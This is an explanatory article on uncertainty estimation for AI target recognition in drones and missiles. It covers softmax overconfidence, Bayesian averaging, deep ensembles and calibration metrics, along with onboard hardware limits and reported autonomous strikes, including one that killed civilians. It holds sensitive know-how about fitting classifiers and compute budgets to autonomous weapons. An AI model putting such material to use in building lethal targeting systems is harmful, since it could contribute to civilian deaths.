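# Deep ensembles and approximate Bayesian uncertainty on embedded targeting hardware

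## What does a model's uncertainty score measure, and why carry one on a weapon?

Automatic target recognition software detects and classifies military objects in sensor data, such as video, infrared images or radar returns. Current systems commonly use neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical weights that engineers set by training on labelled examples. For each object in view, the network outputs a class, such as "tank" or "truck", and a confidence between 0 and 1. That confidence can be close to 1 even for a kind of object that never appeared in the training data.

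Researchers have developed several methods to better measure a model's uncertainty. A deep ensemble averages the outputs of several separately trained networks. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network repeatedly with parts of it switched off at random, and a Laplace approximation estimates a spread of plausible weights around those of a trained network. Most public tests of these methods use ordinary photographs or robots, so applying their results to a drone or a missile is a fairly large extrapolation.

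### Why the computation happens on board

Radio jamming is the main reason to carry an uncertainty score on the weapon itself. TechCentral.ie's *Ukrainian drone pilots use AI to bypass Russian signal jamming* (2025) describes how jamming cuts pilots off from their drones, and how pilots respond with software that analyses the onboard camera's footage and steers to the target without the link. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) relays a Ukrainian ministry's account of the final approach, in which onboard computers take over from manual guidance and analyse live video to identify military equipment. A drone that has lost its link can't use a server on the ground, so the recognition network and any check on it have to share one onboard processor. That processor may well be slow, since *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities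 for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes small, inexpensive chips with limited computing power.

*The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, a 2025 assessment by the Institute for the Study of War, found that drones with machine learning still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target.

An uncertainty score affects a weapon's behavior only if designers attach a rule to it. The usual rule is to abstain when the score passes a threshold, so that the software defers, asks an operator or aborts instead of acting on the prediction. US policy allows for such a rule. The Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires sufficient confidence that a system will complete engagements within limits of time, area and other constraints consistent with the intentions of commanders and operators.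 A system that cannot do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input" before continuing. The clause does not mention classifier confidence, and an uncertainty score is only one possible trigger for it.

The directive's wording may also change. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days. The review was still under way according to *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul that summarizes Washington Post reporting on the UN talks of early September. At those talks, negotiators removed from a draft text the requirement that a person verify AI-identified targets before a strike.

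The uncertainty score matters most when the link is down, because the weapon can then only abort or continue, and no operator can question the score.

### From an image to class probabilities

A classifier passes pixel values through successive layers, each of which multiplies its input by weights and applies a simple nonlinear function. The last layer produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits z into positive numbers that sum to 1:

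pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose the classes are tank, truck and bus, and an image produces logits of 4, 1 and 0. Softmax gives 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. Suppose the camera then captures a combine harvester, and the logits are 2, −1 and −2. All three are lower, which might indicate that no listed class fits very well, but the gaps between them are the same, so softmax again gives 0.936 for "tank". Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, and it divides all the probability among the listed classes, leaving none for "something else". A high softmax probability means that one listed class fits much better than the others, but it doesn't measure how closely the object resembles the training data.

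Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a stronger result for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. As an input is multiplied by a larger and larger factor, the network's largest softmax probability approaches 1. This happens because the network is piecewise linear, meaning it divides the input space into finitely many regions and acts as a linear function plus a constant within each. The scaled input eventually enters a region that extends to infinity and stays there, and the gaps between logits then grow in proportion to the factor. The proof works for almost every starting direction and needs only that no two classes have identical linear coefficients in a region. Temperature scaling, a common correction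 that divides every logit by a fixed constant, does not help, because the gaps still grow without limit.

Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixels have a maximum brightness and so no image can be infinitely far from another. More relevant are their measurements of a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. Its average confidence was 0.949 on new photographs of the same ten kinds and 0.800 on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of them. They then retrained the network to give low confidence on random noise. Average confidence on house numbers dropped to 0.263, but it was still 0.764 on CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of other everyday objects.

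The exact figures come from 2018 networks and are out of date. The pattern is still relevant to targeting, where the likely mistakes involve civilian vehicles that look much like the training data and nothing like noise.

### Averaging over plausible weights

An ordinary network uses a single setting of its weights, although many other settings would have fitted the training data about as well. On familiar images those settings mostly agree, while on unfamiliar ones they may not. The Bayesian approach keeps all of them in play. It assigns each weight setting θ a probability p(θ | D), its plausibility given the training data D, and averages the predictions accordingly:

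p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

Here x is the image and y is the class. The left-hand side is the predictive distribution, which gives the probability of each class after averaging over plausible weight settings. If settings that give "tank" 0.99 and settings that give it 0.01 are equally plausible, and there are no others, the predictive distribution gives "tank" 0.5. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) attributes the overconfidence that Hein and colleagues found mainly to ignoring uncertainty about the weights.

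Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network of useful size, because the distribution over weights is intractable for all but the simplest networks (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026, in the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*). Every practical method approximates the integral or replaces it. Monte Carlo dropout and Laplace approximations draw weights from a simpler distribution, and a deep ensemble takes a plain average of the predictions of a handful of trained networks.

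Even the exact integral would average only over weight settings of one kind of network, given one body of data. If every plausible setting mistakes the harvester for a tank, the average will too. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) treats error from an unsuitable model class as a separate component, which persists even with infinite data.

### Noise in the image and gaps in the training

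Researchers classify uncertainty by what could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the input, so more training data would not remove it. For example, a vehicle that covers a dozen pixels may be a tank or a truck, and training on a million more images that small would not make it possible to tell which. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, such as a vehicle type missing from the training set, and more training data could reduce it.

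The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the choice of model. Haußmann and colleagues give the example of a die roll, which is random for a model that ignores the die's exact motion but predictable, at least in principle, for a model that tracks it. Similarly, the ambiguity of the dozen-pixel vehicle is irreducible for one camera but might disappear with a longer lens or a thermal channel. *Position* (2025), an essay on uncertainty in language-model agents, shows that researchers disagree even about a straight line fitted to curved data. One school calls the leftover error aleatoric because no straight line could remove it, while the other does not because a better-suited model would. Gillis and Trappenberg call the split "a modeling convention". A developer's report that the remaining doubt is aleatoric therefore applies only to one model and one sensor, and does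 not show that the doubt is unavoidable.

The usual way to put numbers on the split starts from entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability:

H[p] = −Σ p ln p

The sum runs over the classes. Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability, and with two classes it peaks at ln 2, or 0.693, when they are level. For an ensemble of M members, where pₘ is the output of member m and p̄ the average of all the outputs, the decomposition is:

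H[p̄] = (1/M) Σₘ H[pₘ] + mutual information

Total entropy is the entropy of the averaged prediction. The mean entropy of the members' individual predictions represents aleatoric uncertainty. Subtracting it from the total gives the mutual information, which represents epistemic uncertainty. Mutual information can be called "disagreement" because it is 0 when all members give the same output and grows as they diverge. The same arithmetic works with weight samples in place of members. Four cases with two members and two classes show how these quantities behave.

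| Member outputs | Averaged output | Total entropy | Mean member entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50/0.50 and 0.50/0.50 | 0.50/0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.99/0.01 and 0.01/0.99 | 0.50/0.50 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| 0.60/0.40 and 0.40/0.60 | 0.50/0.50 | 0.693 | 0.673 | 0.020 |
| 0.99/0.01 and 0.99/0.01 | 0.99/0.01 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

An ensemble's averaged output is 0.50/0.50 when two members both give that output for an ambiguous image, and also when one member outputs 0.99/0.01 and the other 0.01/0.99, each giving near-certainty to a different class. The total entropy is also the same, so only a measure of how much the members' outputs differ can distinguish the two cases.

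The 0.60/0.40 pair illustrates a criticism by Wimmer and colleagues (2023), reported by Gillis and Trappenberg, that members can favour different classes and still register almost no disagreement because each is unsure. The pair in which both members output 0.99/0.01 is more troubling for a weapon. If the object is a harvester and both members confidently misclassify it in the same way, every uncertainty score in the row is low and none of them indicates the error.

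In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue that mutual information only estimates the quantity of interest, which is how much entropy unlimited further data would remove, and that the estimate can be highly inaccurate. Kendall and Gal wrote in 2017 that epistemic uncertainty increases for examples outside the data, a statement Bickford Smith and colleagues consider misleading. Disagreement often rises on unfamiliar inputs, but the mathematics does not guarantee it, so testers have to measure it.

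### How testers grade a score

Distribution shift is any difference between the training data and the data a model receives in use. Fog, snow or a new camera can cause it. An unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution, input is of a kind absent from training. Testers use some measures to check whether the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, and others to check whether its uncertainty score separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones.

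A network is calibrated when its confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. If it assigns 0.8 to each of 100 detections and 80 are right, it is calibrated at that level. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions, weighted by group size. Suppose a network makes 60 predictions at confidence 0.9, of which 48 are right, and 40 at 0.6, of which 24 are right. The gaps are 0.10 and 0, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. The result depends somewhat on how the tester groups the predictions. A confidence score can also have a low ECE and still be useless. If a network gives every image the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy, its ECE is zero, but the score doesn't help the user choose which answers to distrust.

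AUROC is the chance that an uncertainty score ranks a random unfamiliar input above a random familiar one, and a value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Suppose three familiar images score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and two unfamiliar images score 0.3 and 0.5. The unfamiliar image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

FPR95 is the false-alarm rate when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the cases sought. If catching 95 of 100 unfamiliar images also flags 30 of 100 familiar ones, the FPR95 is 0.30. Papers differ on which group is sought. In some it is the familiar images, so a false alarm is an unfamiliar image that passes as familiar.

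Good calibration on familiar data doesn't guarantee good calibration on unfamiliar data, because the test includes only familiar images. Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was right on 91.1% of new photographs of its ten classes, with an average confidence of 94.9%. That gap is less than four percentage points, though errors in opposite directions could hide a somewhat larger ECE. On images of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes, every answer was wrong, but the network's average confidence was still 80.0%, a gap of 80 points.

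When used to detect unfamiliar images, the same confidence score had an AUROC of 0.850 but an FPR95 of 0.783. If familiar images are the positive class, as is natural when the score is confidence, this means that a threshold low enough to accept 95% of the familiar photographs also accepted 78% of the house numbers.

Newer work supports the general point. Haußmann and colleagues note that most uncertainty methods are calibrated only if test data come from the same source as training data, and Gillis and Trappenberg call calibration on familiar data a weak predictor of behaviour when the data change. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, compared many methods on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, using the same basic network. A single ordinary network was highly competitive at abstaining on familiar photographs that it would probably misclassify. Deep ensembles clearly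 beat it at picking out images from quite different collections, one of textures and one of wildlife.

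## What computing hardware do drones and missiles carry?

An uncertainty score usually takes extra computation. An ordinary classifier needs one forward pass (one run of the network) per image, a deep ensemble of five networks needs five, and Monte Carlo dropout needs one for every random sample. The onboard processor may be too slow to run the extra passes in time. *Onboard AI Constraints and Limitations*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, identifies processing speed as the main limit on onboard AI, because the fastest processors are too large and use too much power to carry.

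### Three classes of processor

A microcontroller combines a small processor, memory and input and output circuits on one chip. Drones use microcontrollers for jobs such as reading motion sensors and adjusting motor speeds. These chips typically draw less than a watt and have between tens of kilobytes and a few megabytes of memory, which is enough only for very small neural networks. The company Ultralytics lists its smallest YOLOv8 object detector, YOLOv8 nano, at about 10.7 MB, which is too large for the built-in memory of most microcontrollers.

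An embedded graphics module is a complete small computer with a graphics processor (GPU), which performs many multiplications at once and so suits neural networks. Nvidia's Jetson modules are the most widely fielded chips for onboard AI, according to GovAI's *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, a paper from a research organisation that studies AI governance. NVIDIA publishes these figures for the current Orin generation:

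| Module | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Power | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orin Nano | 4 or 8 GB | 51 or 102 GB/s | 7–25 W | 69.6 × 45 mm |
| Orin NX | 8 or 16 GB | 102 GB/s | 10–40 W | 69.6 × 45 mm |
| AGX Orin | 32 or 64 GB | 205 GB/s | 15–60 W (industrial version to 75 W) | 100 × 87 mm |

According to the module's data sheet (NVIDIA, 2026), the 8 GB Orin Nano's advertised speed of 67 trillion operations per second applies to 8-bit arithmetic in the 25 W mode, on a network with zeros in a regular pattern that the chip can skip. Without those zeros, the speed is 33 trillion in that mode and at most 20 trillion in the lower power modes, less than a third of the advertised figure.

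A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. They can arrange its arithmetic units and memory to match one particular network, which can reduce delay and energy use. But changing the network, such as by adding an uncertainty method, may require a new circuit design.

### Hardware recovered from drones

The best public evidence of what drones carry comes from wreckage. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) analysed a Ukrainian military intelligence database of components from Russian weapons. It counted 465 processors from unmanned aircraft, although this includes every processor that could in theory run AI software. They included Jetson Orin developer kits from a Shahed-136 attack drone and a V2U, a loitering munition that searches for a target and then dives into it. A ZALA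 421-16E carried a Jetson TX2, an older Nvidia module.

Bondar cautions that the presence of such parts does not confirm that a drone operated autonomously. For the V2U, there is also evidence from its communications equipment. The examples Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had mobile-network modems, but those from October and November had no external communication system. The V2U reportedly runs YOLOv5, an earlier detector in the same family. Bondar describes its recognition as based on contrast, shape and motion instead of object classes, which is slightly odd because YOLOv5 normally outputs class labels.

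Her account of the Molniya, a cheap Russian drone made of foam and plywood, is clearer on this point. In the drone's basic version, an operator locks onto a target and the software follows a moving patch that stands out from its surroundings. The software does not classify the object, so it has no class probabilities for an ensemble to average. A reviewer told that a drone has "AI guidance" still needs to ask whether it contains a classifier.

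A strike on 6 July 2026 suggests that some Molniyas now do. A drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. According to drone experts, Ukrainian military commanders and the forensic team that examined the wreckage, an experimental AI system guided it without a human pilot (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, The New York Times). They said operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, where it chose its exact target, most likely propane tanks.

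Investigators found a Jetson Orin computer but no antennas in a Russian drone. Ukrainian officials said the computer's contents were unencrypted and included terrain images for navigation and code showing which types of target the drone was trained to recognise. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) adds that the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals.

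Ukrainian investigators identified the hardware in the drone that killed the civilians, but their identification hasn't been independently confirmed. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules in two other drones, whose wreckage officials showed reporters, were Jetson Orins. The published accounts don't specify the type of Orin module, but Kramer gives a price of a few hundred dollars, so it was probably one of the smaller ones.

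The strike provides evidence about hardware but very little about uncertainty estimation. Neither account mentions whether the software computed an uncertainty score. The drone reportedly crashed into a wall on its way to the petrol station, but a navigation error could have caused that even if the classifier was working well. Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute told Kramer that the drone had been "trained in virtual reality". If so, the software faced distribution shift from takeoff.

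### Power, weight, heat and speed

GovAI describes a stark trade-off between a model's capability and the size, weight and power an aircraft can spare, because more capable models need heavier, more expensive chips that use more power. GovAI therefore expects militaries to put sophisticated autonomy on small numbers of large, expensive systems, or to run it on computers elsewhere, before they put it on mass-produced drones.

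An onboard computer's power draw shortens flight time. Suppose a drone's battery stores 100 watt-hours and its motors draw 200 W, which gives 30 minutes of flight. A computer that draws 25 W reduces this to just under 27 minutes, and one that draws 7 W reduces it to 29. For a lighter aircraft whose motors draw only 50 W, the 25 W computer cuts flight time by a third. Any extra battery or cooling hardware adds weight, so the motors need more power. A module costing a few hundred dollars could also double the price of the Molniya, which Bondar reports was initially around $300.

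Memory is less of a constraint for small detectors. Five copies of YOLOv8 nano would take up about 54 MB, little more than 1% of the memory on the smallest Orin Nano. The operating system, the video stream and the network's intermediate results also need space, but plenty remains. The general-purpose models that GovAI studies need far more memory. GovAI estimates that systems as capable as today's frontier AI won't fit on board most drones for at least one to three years, and even then they may be too slow.

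Heat can slow a processor during a flight. Nearly all the power a chip draws turns into heat, and a sealed airframe may not remove it quickly. NVIDIA rates the Orin Nano for chip temperatures from −25°C to 105°C. As a processor approaches its temperature limit, it normally lowers its clock speed to prevent damage. The power mode also limits clock speed. The Orin Nano's GPU runs at up to 1,020 MHz in the 25 W mode and up to 625 MHz in the others. If running time were inversely proportional to clock speed, a network that took 30 ms at 1,020 MHz would take 49 ms at 625 MHz. A latency figure is therefore hard to interpret without the power mode and temperature at which it was measured.

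The faster a drone or missile closes on its target, the fewer images its software receives over a given distance. At 20 m/s, a drone covers its last 100 metres in 5 seconds, during which a camera running at 30 frames a second takes 150 images. At 300 m/s, a speed chosen only for illustration, the same distance takes a third of a second and yields 10 images. Even an accurate uncertainty score is useless if it arrives too late for the weapon to turn away.

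### A frame budget from a Swedish test

The frame budget is the time available to process one image before the next arrives. At 30 frames a second it is 33.3 ms.

*From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), by the Swedish software company Scaleout, describes a winter test at Karlskoga, in snow and heavy fog at −18°C, in which a drone found, selected and pursued vehicles using only its onboard computer. The drone, an Airolit S1, ran YOLOv8 Nano on a Jetson Orin Nano. Scaleout reports a rate of 30 frames a second at roughly 20 m/s. It aimed for a latency of 30 ms or less, because errors in a target's estimated position grow with both speed and delay. It claims that the "inference pipeline" sustained about 30 ms throughout.

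These figures are the developer's own, and the post omits the number of flights, worst-case latency, power mode and rate of mistaken detections.

*Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Scaleout's software also ran on a loitering munition from the arms manufacturer BAE Systems Bofors in another demonstration in early 2026. The munition ranked several targets, chose an armoured engineering vehicle and attacked it, while a designated pilot stood by as a failsafe. The article's text describes this test and the Airolit drone's as separate, although its headline makes them look like one. It gives the Orin Nano and the 30 ms figure only for the Airolit drone, so neither should be assumed for the BAE munition.

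If the 30 ms is for one forward pass, that pass takes up almost all the time available for each frame. Running a second pass after it brings the total to 60 ms, so the computer can process only every other frame. The table extends this to more passes, assuming that each takes 30 ms and that the software starts on a new image only when it has finished the previous one.

| Forward passes in sequence | Computing time | Frames processed per second | Distance flown meanwhile at 20 m/s |
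|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 ms | 30 | 0.6 m |
| 2 | 60 ms | 15 | 1.2 m |
| 3 | 90 ms | 10 | 1.8 m |
| 5 | 150 ms | 6 | 3.0 m |

Scaleout does not define what its "inference pipeline" includes. It could be the forward pass alone, or it could also include resizing the image and removing duplicate detections. Suppose the forward pass takes 10 ms and the other steps take 20 ms. If the main processor handles those steps for one image while the GPU works on another, three forward passes would keep the GPU busy for 30 ms per frame. The drone could still process 30 frames a second, although each result would arrive after 50 ms instead of 30. The published figure is therefore not enough to determine whether the drone has time for only one forward pass per frame or for three.

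Designers can work around the limit by running several networks side by side, if one of them leaves part of the GPU idle. NVIDIA advertises the Orin Nano as able to run multiple networks in parallel, but they would still share memory bandwidth and arithmetic units, so the time saved has to be measured. The software could also compute the score less often, since a vehicle does not change type between frames. Even if every forward pass takes 30 ms, the unused 3.3 ms per frame adds up to 100 ms each second, enough for three extra passes. The drone would then get one four-pass score for every 20 metres it flies, but the frames that follow would be somewhat delayed.

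The Karlskoga system already relies on the detector's confidence. It gives more weight to higher-confidence detections when estimating position, and after losing sight of a target, the drone resumes steering towards it once a new detection passes a confidence threshold. Scaleout mentions no separate measure of uncertainty. A vehicle that the detector misclassifies with high confidence could pass that threshold. The company acknowledges that camouflage and new kinds of target degrade a fixed model's performance. Its remedy is to retrain the model on data from the field and send out updates, which helps later flights but not the first drone to meet an unfamiliar vehicle.

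### A radar classifier on programmable logic

Repeated forward passes take very little computation if the network is small enough. *Accurate, Low-latency, Efficient SAR Automatic Target Recognition on FPGA* (Zhang, Kannan and colleagues, 2023) describes a radar classifier built at the US Army Research Laboratory and the University of Southern California. It uses synthetic aperture radar, which forms an image of the ground from echoes collected along a flight path.

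Most of a radar image of a vehicle is nearly black, so the network processes only the pixels that remain after those below a brightness threshold are dropped. It treats them as a graph in which each pixel is connected to its immediate neighbours. The network has about 30,000 weights, which all fit in the FPGA's 4.8 MB of on-chip memory. The most accurate conventional network in the comparison has 2.5 million. On MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten types of ground vehicle, the smaller network classified 99.09% of the test images correctly, compared with 99.3% for the larger one.

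The FPGA board took 0.105 ms per image and drew 6.3 W, which works out to 0.66 millijoules per image. The larger network took 12.1 ms on the same board with a general-purpose accelerator design. Multiplying the per-image figures by five suggests that an ensemble of five small networks run one after another would take about 0.5 ms and use about 3.3 millijoules. The fastest conventional network in the comparison needed 0.88 ms for a single pass.

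The measured time starts when the board receives a finished image of one vehicle, so it excludes forming the radar image and finding the vehicle in a wider scene. Zhang and colleagues had small satellites in mind and compared their board with desktop processors, so their 39-fold energy saving is relative to a desktop GPU, not a Jetson. They assessed accuracy, computation, model size, latency and energy, but not calibration or the response to vehicles outside the ten types. The design shows that an FPGA could have time to run an ensemble, but not whether the members would disagree when they should.

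### Missile seekers

Much less is public about missile seekers, the sensors and processors that find and follow a target. Manufacturers rarely disclose a seeker's processor, memory or power budget. Bondar's component counts do not provide these details either, because she kept only the parts from unmanned aircraft out of the many kinds of weapon in the Ukrainian database.

Drone hardware is a poor guide to the hardware in a missile's seeker. A missile may fly much faster and for a much shorter time, with a different power supply and different cooling, and its price may justify custom chips that would be too expensive for a $300 airframe. Some of these differences would allow more computation per image and others less. To find out whether a particular seeker could run an ensemble, a reviewer has to get the frame rate, the time per forward pass and the power limit from its developer.

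## How do deep ensembles produce uncertainty, and why do they work?

If a drone's computer has time for several forward passes per image, it can run several networks and compare their outputs. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell of DeepMind proposed this as a way to estimate uncertainty. Engineers already combined networks to improve accuracy, and the three researchers tested whether this also measured uncertainty better than the approximate Bayesian methods of the time.

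### The training procedure

The designer chooses one network architecture and a number of members, M, with 5 as the recommended default. Each member starts from its own random weights and trains on the whole dataset, in its own random order. The members never interact, so a developer can train them on separate machines at the same time. To classify an image x, the software runs all M networks and averages the probabilities they give to each class y:

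p̄(y | x) = (1/M) Σₘ pₘ(y | x)

The uncertainty score can be the entropy of this average, its largest probability, or the disagreement among the members.

The method also requires the training loss to be a proper scoring rule, meaning that predicting the true probability gives the best expected score. Suppose 70% of the vehicles with a certain blurred outline are tanks and the rest are trucks. Under the logarithmic rule, the score for each prediction is the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. A network that outputs 0.7 for "tank" averages −0.61, while one that outputs 0.99 averages −1.39 because it gives trucks a probability of only 0.01. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is the same rule with the sign reversed, so most classifiers already meet the requirement. But the loss is computed only on training images, so it doesn't directly constrain the output for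 a combine harvester if the training set contains none.

Older ensembles often used bagging, which trains each member on a different random sample of the data. A sample drawn with replacement, and as large as the original set, contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their results worse, so they trained every member on all the data. Their members therefore differ only because of their random initial weights and the random order in which they see the examples.

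### The original test on unfamiliar classes

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested whether uncertainty rose on classes the networks had not been trained on. They showed letters to networks trained on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles to networks trained on house numbers, and ImageNet's other categories to networks trained only on its dogs. Uncertainty on the unfamiliar classes increased as they added networks to the ensemble. With Monte Carlo dropout, entropy on the letters grew much more slowly, and for some letters it stayed near zero, which means the network gave nearly all the probability to one digit.

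The ensemble did not flag every letter equally. Its members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1.

These tests are a decade old, and letters differ from digits more obviously than many civilian vehicles differ from military ones. But Gillis and Trappenberg still rate deep ensembles the gold standard in their 2026 survey, and attribute this to differences between separately trained solutions.

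### Why separate training runs differ

Averaging can help only if the members differ. The benefit can be calculated exactly for the Brier score, which is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, so lower is better. Suppose an image shows a tank, and two members give "tank" 0.9 and 0.3, with the remainder on "truck". Their Brier scores are 0.02 and 0.98, an average of 0.50. The averaged prediction gives "tank" 0.6 and scores 0.32. The improvement of 0.18 equals the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over the two classes. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) shows that this equality holds for every image. An ensemble beats the average score of its members wherever they differ, although it may do worse than the best of them.

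Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, investigated why networks with the same architecture and data differ. They treat the loss as a landscape in which each point is a setting of the weights and the height is the loss. Training starts at a random point and moves downhill until it stops in one of many low regions. They hypothesize that networks from different regions compute different functions, while weight settings sampled around one trained network compute nearly the same function.

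The distance between two networks' weights doesn't show whether they have learned different functions, because swapping two units in the same hidden layer, along with all their connections, changes the weights but not the outputs. Fort and colleagues therefore compared predictions. They trained three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with accuracies of 64%, 71% and 90%, and measured the share of images that two networks labeled differently. Networks from different random starts disagreed much more than snapshots from a single training run, which mostly agreed.

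They then created variants of a single trained network using dropout, steps in random directions, and samples from two kinds of Gaussian distribution fitted to weights from late in training. The variants could lie far from the original in weight space and still give similar predictions. Variants whose predictions differed more tended to be less accurate, whereas independently trained networks made different predictions without losing accuracy. The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and the gap between the two approaches widened with harder problems and more powerful networks.

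Fort and colleagues also took networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested them on photographs of house numbers. They measured the spread of five predictions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which equals the mutual information defined earlier up to a constant factor.

| Source of the five predictions | Disagreement on house numbers |
|---|---|
| Independent training runs | 0.384 |
| Random steps around one network | 0.155 |
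| Snapshots from one training run | 0.153 |
| Gaussian with correlated weights | 0.087 |
| Gaussian with independent weights | 0.034 |

The independent runs disagreed roughly two and a half times as much as the best alternative. This supports the landscape explanation for inputs that, as in the harvester problem, belong to none of the trained classes. However, the networks were small, and higher disagreement on house numbers doesn't by itself show how well a threshold would separate them from familiar images.

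In a further experiment, Fort and colleagues separated the effects of random starting weights and random data order, and found that both added variety but the starting weights added more. Drone developers often start with a detector already trained on general photographs and adapt it to their own targets. If all five members start from the same trained weights, they lose much of the variation that independent starts provide. A reviewer should therefore ask which weights each member started from, since five separate weight files could share one starting point.

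### Are deep ensembles Bayesian?

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues called their method non-Bayesian. In their account, Bayesian averaging assumes that one model is correct and spreads probability over several only because there isn't yet enough data to tell which one it is. An ensemble instead combines models into a more powerful one, which can help when none of them is correct.

Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, reject the distinction between deep ensembles and Bayesian averaging. All members of a deep ensemble have the same architecture and minimise the same loss, so with enough data they should converge on one solution, as a Bayesian average does. More broadly, they argue that the aim is to approximate an integral over plausible weights, and that random draws from the distribution over weights may do this poorly if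 there is time for only five. Two draws from the same low-loss region give similar predictions, so the second adds little. Five networks from five regions capture more of the variation in predictions that the integral averages over.

One test of this argument used a toy curve-fitting problem small enough to calculate the Bayesian answer almost exactly, with 200 runs of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method. An ensemble of 50 networks came closer to that answer than variational inference, a standard Bayesian approximation that in this case covered only one low-loss region. The variational method was extremely overconfident between clusters of data points, where uncertainty should grow. Adding networks brought the ensemble closer to the Bayesian answer, while drawing more samples barely improved the variational method.

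The objection to calling deep ensembles approximately Bayesian is that their members are optimised solutions. A Bayesian average weights every parameter setting by its plausibility, whereas a deep ensemble gives a weight of 1/M to each of the M settings where training stopped and leaves out the plausible settings around them. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, a 2025 work on embedded computing platforms, notes that ensembles have no theoretical guarantee of covering the distribution over weights, though they often work surprisingly well. Abe and colleagues conclude from their experiments that members should not be treated as true samples from that distribution, but they take no position on whether the average is approximately Bayesian.

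Much of this dispute is about what to call the method, since both sides accept that the members come from separate optimisations and that the average is only approximate. Methods with an undisputed Bayesian label have similar weaknesses. The doctoral thesis *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (Technical University of Denmark, 2026) argues that the literature contains a huge number of unprincipled approximations, and that overly simple ones have little or no advantage over an ordinary network. Whether a method is called Bayesian is weak evidence of its reliability in a weapon, because even an exact Bayesian average can fail when the inputs change.

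### Can one larger network do the same job?

Abe and colleagues accept that an ensemble beats its individual members but dispute that it offers anything a larger single network could not. In their most direct comparison, they trained an ensemble of four ResNet-18 image classifiers and a single wider version, WideResNet-18-4, on CIFAR-10. Both had a Brier score of about 0.084 on familiar images and about 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set that other researchers collected by the same procedure. The two approaches also helped on largely the same images. Their improvements over a single ResNet-18 had a correlation of 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on the newer set.

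In a second experiment, Abe and colleagues found that members disagreed more on shifted images than on familiar ones, as expected. But the members' individual predictions were also less certain on shifted images, which gave them more room to differ. Abe and colleagues therefore compared familiar and shifted images on which the members had the same average uncertainty, and the difference in disagreement almost disappeared. The remaining difference was usually a few percentage points or statistically insignificant, with some exceptions on heavily corrupted images. If this result holds generally, most of the evidence that an image is shifted is already present in the members' individual probabilities, and an ensemble's disagreement is a less reliable measure of epistemic uncertainty than the standard decomposition implies.

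They also compared ensembles with 137 single networks on CIFAR-10 and 78 on ImageNet. A single network's accuracy on familiar images closely predicts its accuracy on shifted ones, and the ensembles followed the same trend. The ensembles were more accurate on shifted images because they were more accurate in general.

The experiments do not establish whether a larger network would match an ensemble at flagging an object outside the training classes, such as a harvester. All the shifted images still belonged to classes in the training set, as a snow-covered tank would. The tests with letters and house numbers did use unfamiliar classes, but they did not compare the ensemble with a larger network of equal accuracy. Nor did the comparison by Hofman and colleagues, in which ensembles beat a single network of the same basic design.

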